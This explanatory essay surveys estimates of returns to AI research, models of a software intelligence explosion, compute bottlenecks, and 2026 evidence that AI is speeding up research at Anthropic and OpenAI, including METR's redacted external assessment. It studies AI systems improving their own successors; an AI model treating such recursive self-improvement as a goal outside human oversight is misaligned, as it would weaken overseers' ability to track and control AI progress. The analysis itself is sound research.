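Tadepalli wanted to know how fast AI systems become cheaper to run, since that determines how many automated researchers a given amount of hardware can support. He gave half the weight to the price-based estimate from *The Price of Progress* and a sixth each to three estimates of training efficiency. The weighted average is 0.92 log points a year, and dividing it by staff growth of 0.86 gives an r of 1.07. One training estimate, which counts only gains that are equally large at every scale of compute, is far below the others at 0.09 log points a year. Used alone, it would give an r of about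 0.1.

That figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the entire switch to transformers, which helped even in small training runs. If efficiency doubled about every 13 months, as estimated for a training run fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, r would be about 0.7. So the disagreement over methods that work better at scale could be enough to move the estimate of r from above 1 to below it.

Forethought's own best guess was higher, at 1 to 4. It raised estimates like those in the table to allow for improvements that training efficiency misses, such as better post-training and new capabilities. It guessed that each of these might raise the estimate by up to a factor of two. Forethought also estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware, or 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it thought both might be too high. If they are roughly right, a value above 1 for software would not be unusual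 for a fast-moving technology.

### What counts as research input?

A company's headcount includes people who do no research, so if it hires salespeople faster than researchers, its headcount grows faster than its research staff and the calculation understates r. New researchers may also be less productive than existing ones, in which case headcount exaggerates the growth in research input and the calculation again understates r.

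Language models also draw on ideas from outside language research and AI companies. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a feature of transformers that drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language omits that work, and academic research is also missed if only the staff of AI companies are counted. Academia has probably grown more slowly than the companies, so including it would lower the growth of research input and raise the estimate of r. But many outside ideas might not work at the scale of the largest models, so counting them all equally may overstate their contribution.

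The compute that researchers use for experiments pushes in the other direction. It has grown even faster than staff, so if it counts as a research input, r is lower. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate along these lines, using OpenAI's spending on compute, which grew 1.3 log points a year, and its staff, which grew 0.85. To combine the two they needed to know how much each contributes. They assumed that a company in a competitive market divides its money according to what each input adds, and estimated from OpenAI's 2024 budget that about two-thirds of research spending went on compute. The combined input then grows at:

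0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15 log points a year

They estimate efficiency growth at 1.1, so this method gives an r of about 0.96, roughly half the 1.89 they got by counting papers.

The choice of research input matters about as much as the choice of efficiency estimate. The next table combines three rates of efficiency growth from the studies of training methods with three measures of research input. The first measure, which Tadepalli mentions but doesn't use, is growth of about 23% a year in research and engineering staff across the whole sector.

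| Efficiency growth per year | Staff across the sector (0.21) | Staff at leading companies (0.86) | Company staff and compute (1.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times (training contests) | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2.8 times (8-month halving) | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 6 times (benchmark scores) | 8.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The values range from 0.4 to 8.7. The values in the first column are probably too high for the largest models, since most people in the sector don't work on them. Without that column, the values still range from well below 1 to about 2.

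Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report better data. To estimate r properly, researchers would need to know how each company divides its research spending between people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research, but companies publish very little of this information.

### Delays and changes of pace

Dividing the two growth rates gives r only if efficiency has been growing at a constant rate. Ho and Whitfill assumed this but considered the evidence for it weak, and suggested that efficiency growth may have sped up with reasoning models.

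The law of motion implies that efficiency growth rises gradually when companies suddenly start hiring faster. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.83, so that the true r is 1.2. Research staff have long grown by 0.2 log points a year, and efficiency has grown by 0.24. Then staff growth jumps to 0.86. Over the next two years, efficiency grows by an average of 0.44 a year. Dividing 0.44 by 0.86 would give an estimate for r of about 0.5, less than half its true value.

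The delay between doing research and using the results makes this worse. If a new idea takes a year to reach a finished model, this year's gains come from last year's researchers. A fixed delay makes no difference while staff numbers grow at a constant rate, because last year's growth was the same as this year's. After a hiring boom, the delay makes r look lower than it is.

These errors all come from pairing recent hiring with efficiency gains that came too early to reflect it. If researchers drove the gains, estimates based on staff growth since 2022 may be too low.

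### Did research cause the progress?

The ratio g_A / g_R can be calculated even if research input has no effect on efficiency. Suppose that efficiency improved only because faster computers let people use methods that had been impractical. Better AI systems then attracted investment, which companies spent on staff. If efficiency grew by 1.04 log points a year and staff by 0.86, the calculation would give an r of 1.2, even though hiring more researchers would not raise efficiency.

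This extreme case is unlikely, since researchers clearly find improvements, but a milder version is plausible. AI companies hired rapidly after ChatGPT succeeded, so progress caused at least some of the hiring. Forethought takes seriously the possibility that growing compute was the main cause of past efficiency gains. More compute lets researchers run more and larger experiments, and look for methods that work only at new scales, where the easy discoveries haven't been made yet.

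A statistical test could help by checking whether progress sped up after research input did. It would need a detailed record of efficiency over a period when research input rose and fell independently of everything else. *Estimating Idea Production* warns that such tests often fail even with good data, because no available measure of research input predicts progress better than ignoring research input altogether. Nobody can run the test for language models, because there is only a single average growth rate to work with.

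Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, including one that would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. Because the budgets would be random, a difference in results could not be due to successful researchers attracting more compute. Testing whether an improvement works in the largest models would still require paying for a training run of that size.

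### Returns outside the observed range

Even a perfect estimate of r would describe only the past. There must be some limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do, and Forethought points out that r has to fall to zero as methods approach it. Nobody knows how far away that limit is, or whether r will decline slowly or stay roughly constant until methods are close to it.

Historical estimates also come from a period when compute kept growing. Forethought lowered its guess from 1–4 to about 0.5–2 for a future in which hardware stays fixed. The lower end applies if progress depends on large experiments, and the higher end if researchers can find enough improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts.

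The law of motion may also be inaccurate when research input rises very quickly. Jones designed it for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. It sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at the same time, so it implies that a large enough team could make any amount of progress in five minutes. But experiments take time to run, and some ideas depend on earlier results. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative from the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current level of efficiency limits how much a sudden increase in research can achieve. This alternative is more realistic but even harder to estimate.

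The effect of a sudden increase in research input depends on λ as well as r. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.83 in one field, while λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25 in another. Both fields have an r of 1.2, so steady growth in research input would produce the same long-run growth in efficiency. But if research input suddenly rose tenfold, progress would immediately become ten times as fast in the first field and only twice as fast in the second. Records of steady growth cannot show which field AI research resembles, because λ and β affect steady growth only through their ratio.

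## What happens to the curve when AI does the research?

Until recently, people did nearly all the research, so research effort grew only as fast as companies could hire. AI systems that do research change this, because each improvement in the systems also adds to the effort behind the next one. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is this process repeated, with each machine designing a better successor.

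In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the speed of such a process as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. When AI supplies the effort, optimization power, the top of the ratio, rises as the AI gets better. Recalcitrance may rise too, as the easy improvements run out, so a feedback loop doesn't guarantee an explosion. Princeton CITP's reply to Good gives an example in which intelligence improves at a speed proportional to its own logarithm. The loop never stops, but intelligence rises barely faster than a straight line.

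### When does progress speed up?

The law of motion from the last section gives a version of Bostrom's ratio that researchers can estimate. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is:

g_A = δ·R^λ / A^β

Here R^λ plays the part of optimization power, and A^β that of recalcitrance.

Suppose that AI systems can do everything human researchers do, and that the number of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. (This assumes that better methods make AI cheaper to run at the same rate as they make it cheaper to train.) Replacing R with A gives:

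g_A = constant × A^λ / A^β = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises with efficiency and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, growth slows.

At r = 2, for example, doubling cumulative research quadruples the automated workforce, so the next doubling takes less time. At r = 0.5, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold, so the next doubling takes longer.

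Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) bases its argument on this condition and concludes that r is probably above 1, although published estimates fall on both sides of 1. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, because A measures efficiency rather than intelligence. He considers it something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

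The value of r determines what happens after AI takes over the research, but the takeover itself would also raise the pace once, whatever r is. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. Such companies now employ thousands. With λ at 0.6, a thousandfold increase in research input would make progress about 63 times as fast. Nobody has data on increases that large, and a shortage of compute for experiments would probably prevent much of the gain.

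### Three worked cases

The cases below assume a much smaller initial speed-up. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4 months, half the 8 months estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.6 divided by r. The table also includes r = 1 for comparison.

| r | Each doubling takes | Gain after one year | Time to a 1,000-fold gain | Mathematical limit |
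|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% longer than the last | 6.6 times | 67 months | None |
| 1 | As long as the last | 8 times | 40 months | None |
| 1.2 | 7% less time | 9.4 times | 30 months | About 60 months |
| 2 | 19% less time | 16 times | 19 months | About 21 months |

The limit is the date at which the curve, which is hyperbolic when r is above 1, reaches infinity.

For the first year, it would be hard to tell r = 0.8 from r = 1.2. Efficiency would grow 6.6-fold in the first case and 9.4-fold in the second, a smaller difference than the one between rival estimates of how fast it is growing today. Even at r = 0.8, efficiency would rise 1,000-fold in five and a half years.

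All the curves with r above 1 accelerate, but none has a break. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes only 19% less time than the one before. Forethought stresses that its argument depends only on ordinary software improvements that feed back into research, not on a discontinuous jump in capabilities.

Someone who saw only a developer's released systems might still see a jump, even though progress inside the company was smooth. At r = 2, efficiency doubles four times in the first 12 months and more than nine times in the next 8. If the developer released nothing during those 8 months, its next system would be about 1.7 years ahead of the first year's trend.

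Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation. In the worked cases, a tenfold pace arrives after 19 months at r = 2 but takes four and a half years at r = 1.2. The first doubling would have to take about six weeks for r = 1.2 to produce a tenfold pace in a year and a half. The initial speed-up therefore matters as much to the timing as the value of r does.

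### What ends the acceleration

Efficiency can't become infinite on a fixed number of chips, so r has to fall at some point. If methods could improve only 1,000-fold, the curve for r = 1.2 would end after 30 months, halfway to its mathematical limit, but it would still have covered a very large range. Ord argues that a hyperbolic curve can be a good model for only a short time and still describe most of the rise in capability.

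The equation also assumes that each improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company first has to find a better method, train a system with it and put that system to work. Ord calls the time these steps take the *generation time*, and shows that the growth curve can have a vertical asymptote only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero.

Suppose each generation of AI takes three months. The first doubles AI's efficiency, the second multiplies that by four, the third by eight, and so on. Growth is faster than exponential, but only eight generations fit into two years, so efficiency is still finite at the end, though about 70 billion times higher than at the start. A fixed generation time therefore keeps the curve from becoming vertical, but it slows an explosion only if the gain per generation stays modest.

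Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the worked case with r = 2, the doubling time falls below one month after about 16 months, when efficiency has risen roughly 100-fold. The methods used in a three-month training run started then would be far out of date by the time it finished.

Forethought expects developers to find ways around this, since more efficient methods also shorten training. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training run. Both would help, but they involve tradeoffs. For example, a company that uses a doubling of efficiency to halve its training time can't use the same doubling to train a more capable model.

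### Compute for experiments

The condition r > 1 treats labour as the only input to research. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and that compute stays fixed while the automated workforce grows. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) works out when fixed compute would stop an explosion.

The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute in research. If it is high, a large workforce can make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments more carefully. If it is low, the workforce ends up waiting for results. The following table shows how much total research effort rises when labour grows and compute doesn't, if the two start out equal and equally important:

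| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times the research | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 2,550 times |

With σ at 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for an explosion in each case:

- If σ is above 1, r must exceed 1, as before.
- If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill's reading of OpenAI's 2024 budget gave labour about one-third, so r would have to exceed 3.
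- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

To estimate σ, they collected 27 observations covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute and labor are easy to substitute for each other. This method gave a σ of 2.58, well above 1.

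But the largest training runs also grew, so experiments of similar size need more compute every year. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models instead of the amount of research compute. The resulting σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

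The two estimates conflict because they use different prices to explain the same spending. In both, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The first uses the price of a single operation, which fell, so the growing share implies that companies were replacing labour with something cheaper. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages, so the growing share implies that companies paid more because they had no alternative.

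We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much compute for research as for training. They warn that if this ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, and the second badly wrong, because it effectively treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant.

Which side is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought argues that better methods let experiments use less compute, so researchers can run more of them on fixed hardware. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that better methods don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they raise the effective compute of the experiments and of the largest models equally. Forethought's argument works if results from small models carry over to large ones. Chan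 and colleagues note that some already do, and that more research could improve predictions from small models. But some of the largest past gains, such as those from the switch to transformers, grew with scale, so small experiments would have underestimated them.

In practice, hardware would not stay fixed. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and this makes an explosion more likely than the fixed-hardware models imply. But this second loop is much slower, because chip factories and data centres take years to build.

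### Tasks AI cannot yet do

The discussion so far has assumed that AI does all the research. Tadepalli models the period before that, when AI can do only some of the tasks. He objects to treating research input as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

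His model has two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much AI research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Both have to improve for an explosion to occur.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold back everything else. The most research that unlimited AI labour could support is:

human research × (1 / share of tasks only humans can do)^(1/(1 − σ))

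Here σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, which is different from the substitution between labour and compute in Whitfill and Wu's model. Tadepalli's main estimate is 0.61. At that value, however cheap AI becomes, it can increase research at most about sixfold if it can do half the tasks, and at most about 370-fold if it can do 90% of them.

If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the amount of AI labour stays the same. The company spreads the same compute over more of the work, and total research can never exceed what the existing people and AI systems can supply together.

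Each kind of progress therefore has its own returns, and both must exceed 1. The efficiency returns are the r from the previous section, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.07.

For the capability returns, he had to estimate how fast the share of human-only tasks is shrinking, which nobody observes directly. He assumed that AI can do every research task up to its time horizon and none beyond it. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remained. The horizon has grown 1.93 log points a year since 2023, but only about 46% of that growth comes from better software. This gives:

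capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The 1.31 measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, 0.39 is 1 − σ, and 0.86 is the growth of research staff. Tadepalli's figure before rounding is 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

He then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. Efficiency returns exceeded 1 in 56% of them, capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The draws are more useful for showing what researchers should measure. No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

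The estimate of capability returns is probably less reliable than it looks. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, not to represent the work of an AI company, so the 60% partly reflects the design of the test. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, each doubling of the horizon automates only about 30% of the remaining work. That alone would lower the capability returns to about 1.4, and if no research task could replace another (a σ of zero), they would fall to about 0.5.

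Real research may also be harder to automate than METR's tasks. Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction author writing on the blog Noahpinion, pointed to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models succeeded 80% of the time without human help only on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July's figure was similar to the average for the whole period. If the horizon on real research isn't growing, the capability condition fails. But seven months is a short time, and staff may have assigned harder tasks as the models improved.

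Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments and never reaches full automation. If AI eventually took over the last human tasks, the capability condition would no longer apply, and the outcome would again depend on r and experiments.

Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the compute needed for that process to almost nothing, overall efficiency no more than doubles.

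They also consider an acceleration limited to work that computers can check easily, such as programming and mathematics. AI systems can quickly test a change to an AI system, but testing a new drug still requires slow experiments on living things. Algorithmic efficiency might then accelerate without a similar acceleration in the wider range of economically important abilities.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

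Cunningham and colleagues also estimate the strength of the loop today, while AI is mostly helping human researchers. They measure capability with the ECI and go around the loop one step at a time:

1. A gain of about 15% in algorithmic efficiency raises the ECI by one point.
2. They put r at about 1, because efficiency and research input both grew roughly threefold a year. Another 15% gain in efficiency therefore takes 15% more research input.
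3. The loop sustains itself only if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up from using Claude, or about 9% per point over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

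Naam is more sceptical. He claims that on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

Counting experiments as a research input closes this gap, because the fourfold speed-up applies only to people's work. If labour is a third of research spending and σ is 1, quadrupling labour raises total research effort by a factor of 1.6, or 3% per ECI point. The loop would then need to be about 5 times stronger. If the true speed-up were only twofold, the loop would need to be about 11 times stronger. Naam's range is therefore reasonable for now if compute for experiments is an important constraint.

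### Why the answers differ

Each of these models combines r with a second quantity, the percentage by which research input rises when efficiency rises 1%. Call this the *pass-through*. The loop sustains itself if r multiplied by the pass-through is above 1. In the table, the first row uses the range of r that Chan and colleagues take from Ho and Whitfill:

| Model | r | Pass-through | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
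| Forethought: AI does all the research | 1.2–1.9 | 1 | 1.2–1.9 |
| Tadepalli: main estimate, in the long run | 1.07 | 1 | 1.07 |
| Cunningham and colleagues: since February 2025 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| The same, if labour is a third of research | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Whitfill and Wu: σ below 1, in the long run | Any | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |

The values of r are fairly close together, and most of the disagreement comes from the pass-through. Forethought's value of 1 describes AI systems that do all the research and don't run short of compute for experiments, while Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 describes AI as an assistant. Both results could be right, since the loop could be too weak now and strong enough after full automation. But Forethought's result conflicts with the last row, because automating every researcher would not create more compute for experiments.

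When the product is close to 1, however, small differences in r can change the answer. If r is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models, the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation falls from 15% per ECI point to about 8%. Their figure of 9% would then be enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold speed-up came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points was worth about 19%, which is above the original threshold. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the paper, call its calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

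## Has AI's help with research already steepened the curve?

Estimates of the loop's strength depend on how much AI speeds up researchers, and most of the evidence for that is researchers' own guesses. Another approach is to check whether capabilities are rising faster at a company that uses AI heavily in its research. METR did this at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration.

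### The assessment of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's summary, reproduced on the blog thezvi, says that Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, and that they interviewed about 15 employees. But they did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models or to Anthropic's internal systems, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

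Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for measuring capability, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and put the new trend at about 29 points a year, which means the old one was about 15.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's staff can use such models in their research before release, so public releases may show an acceleration late. METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, because METR's includes the newer models.

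Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and is 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. The lower figure is consistent with Anthropic partly catching up with its rivals, because progress in its own models would then speed up more than progress in the best models overall. METR judged the overall acceleration to be "around twice", but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

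METR also gave reasons why the estimate might be too high. The index measures tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

### How METR divided the credit

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already increasing its training compute before October 2025, so the old slope includes the effect of that growth. Compute would have to grow faster than before to steepen the curve, and METR had the company's internal figures to check whether it did.

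Other inputs could still have contributed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This does not necessarily contradict METR, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. METR saw records of some of these, but outsiders cannot work out from its public report how much each contributed.

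METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The curve is rising 1.9 times as fast as before, so AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without AI's help, progress would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, so the 80% doesn't apply to the whole year.

Anthropic's earlier account of Claude Mythos Preview fits this. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a passage in which the company, after interviewing the people involved, attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Mythos Preview falls in the period of faster growth, so if it was a one-off jump, part of the 1.9 comes from that jump rather than from a steeper trend. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data well, though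 a jump alone does not.

Outsiders can't properly check the 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Their agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

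METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, even with full access to it. The steeper slope is therefore better supported than the explanation for it. But METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so it was probably not trying to confirm a view it already held.

### From lines of code to the slope

AI companies publish many figures that sound more dramatic than a doubled slope. They describe four different quantities:

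- the share of code that AI writes
- how much more each person gets done
- how much more research the company produces
- how fast capability rises.

Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its software. That share alone doesn't show whether the company has become more productive. If Claude took over all the coding but produced the same code at the same speed, its share would rise to 100% without any increase in the company's output.

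Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic called this figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that eightfold growth in code still implies that researchers became more than twice as productive. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI tools made them about three times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. People can produce more with AI by doing tasks they would previously have skipped as not worth the time.

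A rough calculation shows how an eightfold rise in code can have little effect on capability. It uses the simple model in which σ is 1, so a gain in one part of the work raises the total by that gain to the power of the part's share:

| Quantity | Assumption | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | Anthropic's figure | 8 times |
| Individual productivity | Coding is a third of the work | 2 times |
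| Research output | Labour is a third of research, and compute for experiments is fixed | 1.26 times |
| Slope of the capability curve | Better methods supply half of the growth in effective compute | 1.13 times |

In the last step, half of the slope increases by 26%, which makes the whole slope 13% steeper. A curve rising 15 points a year would then rise 17, a difference that would be very hard to detect in one year of noisy scores. The shares are illustrative, but reasonable changes to them don't alter the pattern.

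Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes this argument in reverse. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) If AI has doubled the slope without faster growth in compute, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. The next table works this out for two of METR's estimates, giving AI 80% of the credit and otherwise using the same model:

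| Slope compared with before | Speed-up in better methods from AI | Labour speed-up if labour is half of research | Labour speed-up if it is a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times | 4.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 6 times | 15 times |

Cotra gets a range of about 4 to 9, then raises it to perhaps 10 because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls. They estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. However, METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not add up to a gain for the whole company.

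A tenfold speed-up is also far larger than other estimates from 2026. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as one as useful as every employee doing everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and considers even that very unlikely. Either Anthropic's newer internal models are much more useful than Mythos was, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR believes. If the acceleration was really 1.4, the required speed-up would be much easier to believe.

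### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic's estimates have moved towards METR's. Its February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey asking staff how useful its models were. METR (2026) criticised the survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In August, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). It was less confident in this assessment than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for the models.

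KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR had also seen a private version of the August report and thought the public one understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

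In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already met both conditions. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its thresholds.

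### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often AI agents used by the company's researchers complete research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

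Naam finds OpenAI's data much less impressive. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His earlier figure for OpenAI was about 15 minutes, so this horizon has hardly changed.

Both descriptions can be accurate. The next table gives a rough estimate of the time horizon in each month. It comes from drawing a success curve like METR's through OpenAI's two rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

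| Success rate | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely grows. Agents complete many more long tasks than they used to but still fail a fair number of short ones. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.) The 50% horizon is more relevant when AI assists a researcher, who can discard its failures. The 80% horizon matters more for an AI system that runs a whole research project, because it has to complete many tasks in a row.

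Neither trend is certain, because the tasks changed as well as the models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. The success rates understate progress if researchers gave agents harder work as the models improved, but exaggerate it if researchers learned to avoid giving agents unsuitable tasks.

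An agent can complete a task without producing good research. According to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to fix. The agents also struggle to plan experiments and judge research.

People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Those working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

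### From OpenAI's use of agents to its progress

OpenAI's staff use agents far more than they did a few months ago. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the median researcher used about $2,400 of agent time a day in October, up from $1,500 in September. Each researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. These figures measure agent use and don't show how much faster research is going, since a researcher who runs six agents may still spend the day checking their work.

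The number of experiments per researcher is closer to a measure of output. It reached a record in August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI also gave its researchers more compute during that period, so some of the rise would probably have happened without agents.

A survey of 101 OpenAI researchers gives a better idea of what the agents are worth. The median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. In a separate question about compute, the median answer was 30%. If we again assume that labour makes up a third of research and compute two-thirds, losing that headcount would cut research output by 16%, and losing that compute would cut it by 21%. To just make up for these losses, the agents would have to raise output by about 19% and 27% respectively.

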